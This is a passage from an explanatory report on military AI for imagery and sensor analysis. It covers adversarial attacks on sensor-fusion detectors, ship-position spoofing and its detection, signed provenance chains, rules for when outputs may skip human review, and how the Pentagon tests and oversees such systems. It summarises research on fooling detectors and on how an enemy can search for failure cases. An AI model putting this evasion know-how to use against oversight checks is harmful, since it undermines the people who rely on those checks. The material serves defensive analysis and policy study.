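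A shared database has the same effect. At Minab, anyone who looked up the school's site in the target database would have found the same outdated entry. Sensors can also share a flaw. If a drone and a ship both use satellite navigation, one spoofing transmitter could falsify both positions. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that a second detection model may add little if its design is similar to the first, because the same attack is then more likely to fool both.

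If every report lists the identifiers of the images and intercepts it is based on, software can catch the simplest cases of double counting by counting those originals instead of the reports.

### Attacks on combined sensors

Many systems use sensor fusion, in which one model combines data from several sensors into a single answer. This can improve accuracy at night or in fog, but the user may never learn that the sensor readings conflicted.

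Most public experiments on attacking such models concern self-driving cars. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models that combine a camera with radar by corrupting recorded street data from one sensor at a time. Severe blurring of the camera images cut one object detector's average precision by 25 per cent, while deleting 70 per cent of the radar points cut it by only 3 per cent. The same blurring made the errors of a model that estimates distances about five times as large.

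The models generally found objects in the camera image first and then kept only the radar points that matched, so corrupt radar data did little harm and good radar data couldn't make up for a ruined picture. These results therefore don't mean that radar is hard to attack. The experiment covered only fused models, so it doesn't show whether they were more or less robust than camera-only models.

Ordinary test scores don't show a buyer which sensor a model depends on. *Impact of architecture on robustness and interpretability of multispectral deep neural networks* (2023) compared models that used colour and near-infrared overhead images, and found that models with almost identical accuracy relied on the infrared band to very different degrees. Most detectors that combine optical and radar images also assume that both are available and aligned, according to *Towards Robust Optical-SAR Object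 Detection under Missing Modalities* (2025), so an enemy may be able to disrupt them by blocking only one.

An attacker can also deceive both sensors at once. Khan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted matching false data into camera and lidar recordings of 400 street scenes and deceived a model that combines the two 85.5 per cent of the time. The simulation didn't test whether anyone could produce the false signals on a real street. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on self-driving vehicles, lists an earlier experiment with physical objects that both camera and lidar missed. For drone images, *CDUPatch* (2025) claims that a single pattern can mislead detectors that combine colour and infrared.

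Sensor fusion can make a model more or less robust, depending on how the model uses each sensor. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes experiments in which training a model against attacks on one sensor made it weaker against attacks on another. The survey also describes a certified defence for models with several inputs.

### Checking a boat's label against its movement

Keeping the sensors' results separate lets software raise an alarm when they disagree. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, tested this idea on the problem of explosive drone boats approaching a port. A shore camera labels each boat, radar measures how it moves, and software checks whether boats of that type usually move that way.

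Patches on the hull hid the boat from the camera in up to 29 per cent of attempts, but none of 420 tested configurations changed its label from hostile to harmless. A simple check for radar tracks that the camera has missed can catch a hidden boat, but not a drone boat disguised as a pleasure craft, because both sensors detect the disguised boat.

Reifschneider therefore compared two tests of movement. One flags a boat that is fast for its type, and the other flags a boat that is closing on the port unusually fast. When boats labelled as recreational headed straight for the port at 15 to 20 knots, from within four nautical miles, the closing test flagged 94 to 95 per cent. The speed test flagged 12 per cent, presumably because many pleasure boats go that fast. A boat could go slowly enough to avoid being flagged by either test, but it would then need about 31 minutes to cover six nautical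 miles. In the worst case, a boat turns towards the port late and the warning shrinks to about a minute.

The two tests together raised false alarms on 4.9 per cent of harmless traffic and 12.3 per cent of recreational boats. A harbour with 200 recreational approaches a day would get about 25 false alarms a day. The attacks were simulated, and recorded transponder tracks were used in place of radar data, so real radar data might give worse results.

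### Checking a ship's reported position

Comparing a ship's transponder position with a satellite image can provide very strong evidence of a false report. The US Coast Guard boarded the tanker Skipper in December 2025. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) found that a European radar satellite passed over the tanker's reported position in the Persian Gulf on 6 July and recorded no ship there, although the Skipper is 333 metres long and should have been obvious. Another tracking group placed it at an Iranian oil terminal two days later.

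The reverse mismatch, a radar echo with no transponder signal, is much weaker evidence of deception. ESA's *Map reveals untracked fishing vessels around Sicily and Tunisia* (2024) reports that about 75 per cent of the world's industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking. The law also doesn't require every boat to broadcast.

Satellite images can also expose false tracks of ships that weren't broadcasting. In 2021, Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* identified nearly 100 American and European naval vessels with suspicious tracks and used satellite images to confirm that the positions of 15 were false. Some of the suspicious tracks put NATO warships inside Russian territorial waters, where a false report could have provoked a confrontation.

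Software can now do part of this work in orbit. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (2026) describes onboard software that matches ships between successive satellite images. When the team checked the matches against transponder data, precision and recall both exceeded 0.80 for all but one pair of images. The software also found a ship off Dakar in both images that wasn't broadcasting. It was less accurate in crowded anchorages, where similar ships occupy the same area. Nasios and Vogklis (2025) report that a system comparing radar images with transponder data around Denmark has performed steadily for six years.

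Without an image, software can still test whether the reported movement is possible. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 367,000 vessels over the winter of 2024–25. Their program predicts each ship's next position from its speed and heading. It flags a report more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, a speed above 60 knots, or a position on land. The program counts an episode only if at least 70 per cent of a ship's reports over 30 minutes fail, and it suspects interference only if several ships show the same problem in the same area.

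This produced 31 hotspots, at least 22 of which showed strong evidence of spoofing. Thirteen matched interference that others had documented. In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, the program flagged a median of less than 0.1 per cent of ships and never more than 1 per cent. It also detected spoofing in the Red Sea five months before the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground there in May 2025.

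Nobody knows how much spoofing the program missed. It can't detect a shift of less than 5 kilometres, which can be enough to move a ship across a maritime border, or interference that lasts less than half an hour. It would also exclude a case like the Skipper's, in which only one ship was affected. It requires several ships because a single strange track often comes from a faulty transmitter. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), a similar tool, flagged places around Amsterdam, Stockholm and Fort Lauderdale where the cause may have been bad data.

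Authenticated signals can help a receiver reject forged data before it calculates a false position. Galileo, the European Union's satellite-navigation system, sends a code with its navigation data and later releases the key needed to check that code. A forger who doesn't yet have the key can't produce a valid code for false data. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) calls this the only such service in operation, but shows that some attacks can still get past it, partly because receivers need to know the correct time. Authentication also doesn't stop jamming or prevent a crew from entering a false position. Published detection rates from ships using the service are hard to find.

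### What a digital signature proves

An intruder who can alter files could change the optical and radar images so that they agree. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) raises the same problem for cars and suggests either sensors that an attacker can't reach by the same route or hardware that verifies each sensor's output.

Digital signatures are one way to trace an image to its source. A computer inside the camera calculates a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. It then uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the image, but can't use that key to forge a signature.

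The analyst, however, rarely sees the exact file that the camera signed. Software on the ground corrects distortions, cuts the image into tiles and draws boxes on it, and any change to the pixels invalidates the original signature. Each program therefore has to check its input, record what it did and sign the result. C2PA, an industry standard for photographs and video, specifies how to attach signed records of this kind. An unbroken chain of these records would let an analyst trace a box on the map back to the sensor and see when three reports depend on one image. But if an intruder controls the tiling software and its key, the software will sign whatever the intruder puts in. It isn't publicly known how widely military systems sign imagery from sensor to screen.

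Even a perfect provenance chain proves only that nobody altered the file without leaving a record. It doesn't prove that the scene was what it appeared to be, so a signed photograph of an inflatable jet can be unaltered and still mislead an analyst. A drone with a spoofed navigation receiver will sign a real picture with a false location. An outdated image of Minab would also pass the check, although a signed date would make its age harder to overlook. A missing signature is weak evidence of forgery, because older archives contain many unsigned pictures.

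### What analysts add

An analyst can ask why an air force that is short of jets would leave one in the open near the front, or why no fuel truck has visited it in a week. Someone who knows the enemy's decoys can also correct the likelihood ratios. If the decoys look perfect in photographs, the optical image's ratio should be close to 1 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. But an enemy who knows what analysts expect can build the deception around those expectations.

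There is little public evidence on how well analysts spot decoys, and nobody publishes a count of the ones they recognised and ignored. Russia claimed to have hit a real Ukrainian Su-25 attack jet when its drone had destroyed a copy, according to TWZ's *Inflatable Ukrainian F-16 Decoy Emerges At Defense Show*. That suggests the copy worked, unless the claim was propaganda.

Researchers have tested people more often on fabricated images, though mostly on everyday pictures. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), participants told real portraits from generated ones 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) reports that results in a large international study of images, audio and text were often at or below chance. Some people do much better. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated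 Images* (2025), 34 per cent of those who judged at least ten images got nine or more of the first ten right, compared with about 1 per cent expected from guessing. Everyone who reached ten images had chosen to keep going, so this group may have been unusually interested or skilled. None of the studies shows how well a trained analyst would judge a satellite image. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) describes software for detecting fake satellite images as still at an early stage.

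Looking for the original of a suspect image seems to work better than examining the suspect image itself. In March 2026 the Tehran Times published a satellite image that supposedly showed a destroyed American radar in Qatar. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) reported that researchers traced it to an older Google Earth picture of a base in Bahrain, partly because a row of cars was parked identically in both. Another fake from the same war had gibberish coordinates. Researchers solved these cases, so we can't tell from them how many better fakes passed unnoticed. Independent checking also became harder during the war because the satellite company Planet Labs extended its delay on releasing images of the region from four days to two weeks, The Decoder reported.

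Too much suspicion also causes errors. At first, participants in the photorealism study called images fake 63 per cent of the time. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, warn that generative AI lets every side in a war cast permanent doubt on documented events. The Tehran Times picture was false, but genuine Planet images showed damage to the American system in Qatar, according to a Financial Times analysis cited in Hindustan Times' *AI-modified satellite images spark new wave of misinformation online amid US-Iran war*. An analyst who rejected the claim of damage because the picture was false would have missed a real strike.

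## When could a step safely run without human review?

Checking a picture against radar or tracing it to its source takes time, and agencies already leave most detections unchecked. For each step, they have to decide whether human review is worth the time.

### A rule for deciding

Let e again be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong and m the chance that a reviewer misses an error. If H is the harm from an uncaught error and C is the cost of reviewing one output, including any harm from the delay, review is worth having when

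e × (1 − m) × H > C.

The left side is the average harm that review prevents per output. Dividing both sides by e × (1 − m) gives a break-even harm, C ÷ (e × (1 − m)). Staff then only have to judge whether an error would do more harm than that, without an exact figure for H.

The numbers in this table are invented, and for now C includes only an analyst's time.

| Step | Outputs that are wrong | Errors the reviewer catches | Time to check one output | Break-even harm, in analyst time |
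|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking one-minute clips of archive video as empty | 0.1% | 70% | 1 minute | 24 hours |
| Issuing a count of the ships in a port | 10% | 90% | 10 minutes | Just under 2 hours |
| Nominating a target for a strike | 2% | 60% | 12 minutes | 17 hours |

A clip that the software wrongly marks as empty is still in the archive, so an analyst can find it later if an investigation leads there. Few such mistakes would add 24 hours of work, so this step can run without review. It would need review if the agency deleted the "empty" clips or used the same software on live video of the road ahead of a convoy. Permission to skip review should therefore be granted separately for each use of the software. Croxton reports that every US combatant command now uses Maven, and that the Pentagon also uses it for logistics and budgeting, where people can often correct a mistake before it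 hurts anyone.

A wrong ship count does little harm in a monthly trade report. But if the error makes it look as though a fleet has sailed, commanders could send patrol aircraft to search empty sea, which would cost far more than two hours of an analyst's time. An agency could issue routine counts without review and have a person check any sharp change, such as a fall from 40 ships to 12. This check would miss a real departure if the enemy left decoys in place of the ships, because the count would stay steady.

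Review of strikes easily passes the test, because a family's lives matter far more than 17 hours of staff time. Delay and mistaken rejections make the decision harder. Of 1,000 nominations, 20 are wrong, and the reviewer stops 12 of them. Suppose the reviewer also rejects 2 per cent of the 980 correct nominations, or about 20, and another ten real targets escape during the delay. Review then prevents 12 wrong strikes but loses about 30 real targets. Most people would accept that if the targets were parked supply trucks. If they were launchers about to fire at a city, each one lost could also kill civilians, and a commander might reasonably want a faster check.

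### What the rule omits

The basic rule ignores correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. If r is the share of correct outputs rejected and G the loss from each, review is worth having when

e × (1 − m) × H > C + (1 − e) × r × G.

Accountability is harder to quantify. A court can ask a person who approved a strike for their reasons, and an army can discipline them. This accountability has some value even if the person catches few errors, but much less if they had only 11 seconds to review each target.

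The rule also allows a large enough benefit to outweigh any harm. Under the law of armed conflict, saving time can't justify attacking people the attacker knows are civilians, and commanders must do what is feasible to verify a target, regardless of the calculated benefit. The people who would die from a software error are also not the ones who benefit from the time saved. It makes more sense to decide first which steps always need human review, and to use the rule for the others.

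### Thirty thousand clean trials

The rule needs a value for e, and very low error rates take a lot of testing to establish. Suppose an agency wants to drop review because its software is wrong less than once in 10,000 outputs. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

By convention, testers rule out any error rate that would produce an error-free test less than 5 per cent of the time. After n trials without an error, the highest rate they can't rule out is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 error-free trials support a claim that the error rate is below 1 per cent, and a claim that it is below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000. If one error occurs, the agency needs about 47,000 trials in total to support the 1 in 10,000 claim.

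The trials also have to be independent. At 30 frames a second, 30,000 frames are less than 17 minutes of video, which might show only a single parked truck. Someone also has to know the right answer for each trial. Labelling 30,000 pictures at a minute each takes 500 hours, and if people mislabel even 1 per cent of them, their mistakes will far outnumber the software's.

To show that a detector misses fewer than one launcher in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 independent pictures of launchers, in varied weather and terrain. Image tiles without launchers can't show how often the detector misses one. Combat wouldn't supply enough trials quickly. Even if investigators had confirmed that all 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war with Iran were correct, the result would support only a claim that the error rate was below about 1 in 4,300.

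According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. Small changes to the input can change their outputs, and a vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters with no simple meaning. Developers also change the systems often, so results from one version may not apply to the next. The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development and adding formal methods, which prove mathematically how software will behave. The certified defences against patches offer such guarantees only against small patches and for some images.

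### When an enemy looks for the failures

Testing a model on pictures free of adversarial interference gives an estimate of its average error rate on similar pictures. That estimate may not hold against an enemy, who doesn't choose pictures at random.

Suppose a detector misses launchers in only one of every 10,000 possible paint schemes, and the enemy has a copy of the detector. If the enemy tries 30,000 random schemes on a computer, it has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that the detector misses (1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰⁰⁰). The agency needed the same number of trials to support its claim. The enemy can then paint every launcher that way, and if the scheme works outdoors, the detector's miss rate rises from 0.01 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. The agency's test was correct, but it no longer represents the launchers the detector will be used on. An attacker who calculates each change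 instead of guessing would need far fewer tries.

In practice, the enemy may have no copy of the model, and printed patterns meant to fool it often fail from high altitude. The enemy also needs a reason to make the effort. Few enemies would gain much from corrupting the sorting of old video, so a measured error rate is a fairly good guide to how often that step will fail. It is a much poorer guide for strike nominations, where one deception could hide a missile battery or lead an army to bomb a school.

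Software that keeps learning after an agency approves it is another problem. In *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* (Homeland Security News Wire), Ayeza Areej, a researcher at the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies in Islamabad, argues that certification means less once such software adapts to conditions its testers never saw. An enemy could use camouflage and electronic warfare to influence what it learns. Areej gives no example of a weapon already adapting in combat, and an agency can avoid the problem by freezing the model between tests.

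### Checking some outputs instead of all

An agency that stops checking every output can have people audit a random sample, including data that the software discarded. If the software discards 100,000 one-minute clips a day, watching them all would take 1,667 hours, but watching a sample of 100 would take less than two. If auditors find no targets in 3,000 clips over 30 days, the agency can claim that fewer than 0.1 per cent of discarded clips contain a target. If auditors spot only 70 per cent of targets, as reviewers of rare targets might, that limit rises to 0.14 per cent.

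Audits measure errors but seldom stop them, because 99.9 per cent of each day's discarded clips still go unwatched. Audits therefore suit the archive and the routine ship counts better than strikes. Auditors can find more mistakes by sampling heavily from clips that scored just below the detection threshold, but they then need to correct for the uneven sampling when they estimate the overall error rate. They also need some random clips, because an enemy's trick may give a clip a very low score.

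An alarm for distribution shift can warn that earlier test results no longer apply. Suppose 2 per cent of image tiles normally produce a detection, but today 3 per cent of 10,000 tiles do. If the tiles are independent, chance alone would usually move the figure by only about 0.14 percentage points, so something has probably changed. The cause could be snow, a new camera or an enemy. Hiding three launchers won't noticeably change the figure, so such alarms are more useful for detecting the effects of bad weather than careful deception.

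Red teams look for the worst cases that random tests are likely to miss. If a red team fools the software, the agency has found a weakness to fix. If the team fails, the agency has learned only that this team didn't succeed with the time and information it had.

An alarm is useful only if people can take over when it goes off. The air force with 30 drones needed 50 analysts on duty to watch all its video and five to check the alerts from good software. If it keeps only five, they can watch just a tenth of the video when the software fails in the first snow. Keeping a reserve of trained analysts would reduce the promised saving.

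Finally, each update to a model restarts the count of clean trials, because a retrained model can fail on pictures that the old one got right. A team that retrains overnight, as the American cell supporting Ukraine did, can't label 30,000 new pictures each time. Developers can rerun an old test set in minutes to catch obvious failures, but if they use the same set for months, they may end up tuning the model to it. People could check more of the outputs in the first days after each update, when the agency knows least about the new version.

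### Accreditation at NGA

In its accreditation trial, NGA evaluates "the methodology and robustness" of a programme's procedures for developing and testing models, according to its press release (NGA, 2024). The trial therefore assesses how developers work and doesn't certify that a model is accurate enough to run unreviewed. Whitworth, then NGA's director, told the Defense Writers Group that the agency would "expect" an accredited model behind identifications that analysts call confirmed or probable. He wouldn't say whether it would require accreditation of commercial suppliers. NGA also started a training course for people who write or use its AI, and they sign a pledge to do so responsibly.

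By 2026, NGA was inviting companies to submit computer-vision models to a 90-day accreditation process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. That is fast for a government approval but much too slow for a model that changes overnight. Accrediting the developer's procedure could also cover later updates, provided someone checks that the developer keeps following it.

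Whitworth seems to have wanted more than accreditation for the most serious decisions. He told The Cipher Brief that warning and positive identification were a "no-fail mission" and that he looked for several overlapping sources before relying on an identification.

No public rule from the United States, Britain or NATO appears to set an error rate below which software may replace a reviewer. NATO's principles and Britain's JSP 936 directive make people responsible for military AI, but commanders must still judge how much checking is enough.

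### What GARD produced

DARPA ran the GARD programme to develop defences against broad categories of attack. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* criticises the usual tests of robustness as too simple to be relevant to security. Researchers from IBM, Google, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Two Six Technologies built a software toolbox, a benchmark dataset, training materials and a virtual testbed called Armory, all of which outside researchers can use.

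DefenseScoop (2024) quoted DARPA official Matt Turek as saying that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against physical attacks and added noise. DARPA gave some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and planned to wind the programme down in fiscal year 2024. Even the best available defences can still fail against an attacker who has studied them, and public figures on how well these defences protect military systems are hard to find. GARD's most useful result may be the testbed, because it lets an agency repeat the same attacks after every update.

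### Cuts at the Pentagon's testing office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), in 1983 to oversee realistic tests of weapons independently of the services that buy them. In December 2024 the office issued *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Less than six months later, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to cut most of its civilian staff.

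Sources give different figures for the staff cut. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists civilian posts that add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026, so the office has regained some of them. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), which reports on the same audit, gives a starting figure of 126 posts, of which 106 were filled. The office oversaw 265 programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025. Staff told GAO that some programmes were removed after being cancelled or merged, and others because the office decided it no longer needed to oversee them.

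Hegseth said that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the fielding of weapons, and estimated savings of $300 million a year. He had some support from outside the administration. Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under President Biden, said the Pentagon's testing-oversight office added value but was burdensome, and that scaling it back "might make some sense" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*). Former officials told Defense One that the staff cut might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, 2025).

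Others were much more critical. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, predicted that it would "unquestionably fail". William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon purchasing under Biden, doubted that the services' own testers had the clout to get problems fixed. He also thought the need for expert testers would grow as weapons used more AI.

GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but gave the remaining staff more work than they could handle. Some now oversee programmes outside their expertise, and staff said troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented problems. Breaking Defense mentions a gap in electronic warfare, which covers jamming and spoofing. The end of a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. Some of this evidence comes from staff whose own office had shrunk, and it describes a risk, not a known failure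 in the field. The office, DOT&E, says in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it continued to ensure adequate testing.

Outsiders now have less information to settle the disagreement. As of May 2026, the office hadn't sent Congress a required report on the effects of the cuts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By the end of July, it had taken its unclassified annual reports off its website, according to a letter to Hegseth released by Senator Warren's office (2026). The stated reason was operational security, but the watchdog group POGO questions whether that can override laws requiring the Pentagon to publish such reports.

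Software that only analyses images may never have been on the office's list, since the list covers weapon programmes. Some weapons can also escape close oversight. Staff told GAO that the services might use a faster purchasing route, the "middle tier", to avoid certain tests. GAO counted only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts on the list in February 2026, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office.

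### Is review too slow against a fast enemy?

The Pentagon's leaders see delay as a danger. Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 memo on AI that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, ordered its AI office to rank certain projects "by speed and impact". Hegseth also said that barriers to testing and evaluation now counted as "operational risks", and he let a special team waive requirements not set by law, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

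In combat, the argument for skipping human review can be strong. If an enemy can find and hit a launcher in two minutes, a force that spends 12 minutes reviewing each target may lose its own launchers first. The harm from delay, C, is then very high, and review could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

The need for quick decisions in combat is a poor reason to rush testing beforehand. The less time people have to check outputs in battle, the more they depend on an error rate measured in advance. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, an opinion piece, complains that the strategy measures success by how quickly the military adopts technology, not by how reliable it is. This criticism is a little unfair because the strategy's ranking also includes impact, but a project can have a large impact and still be unreliable.

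Many targets, like the site at Minab, also don't need to be struck quickly. And speed can help an enemy who uses decoys, because an army that fired at every detection without checking it could waste missiles even faster than Russia reportedly did on Ukraine's wooden decoy launchers.

Commanders can also do part of the review before a battle, by approving an area, a type of target and a period in which software may act without further approval, and by excluding known schools and hospitals. This could work against missiles over open water. It is much harder in a town, where a correct check may be out of date within hours.

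Sometimes no review is possible because the enemy has jammed the radio link. Homeland Security News Wire reports a Ukrainian developer's claim that drones cut off from their operators used onboard AI to find and attack Russian soldiers. It also reports that a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 apparently had no antenna for contact with an operator. An armed force that expects jamming has to decide before launch whether a drone that loses its link may attack or must abort. Aborting wastes a drone and may spare a real target. That could be a serious loss over a trench line that civilians left long ago, but in a city it is much less serious than a wrong attack.
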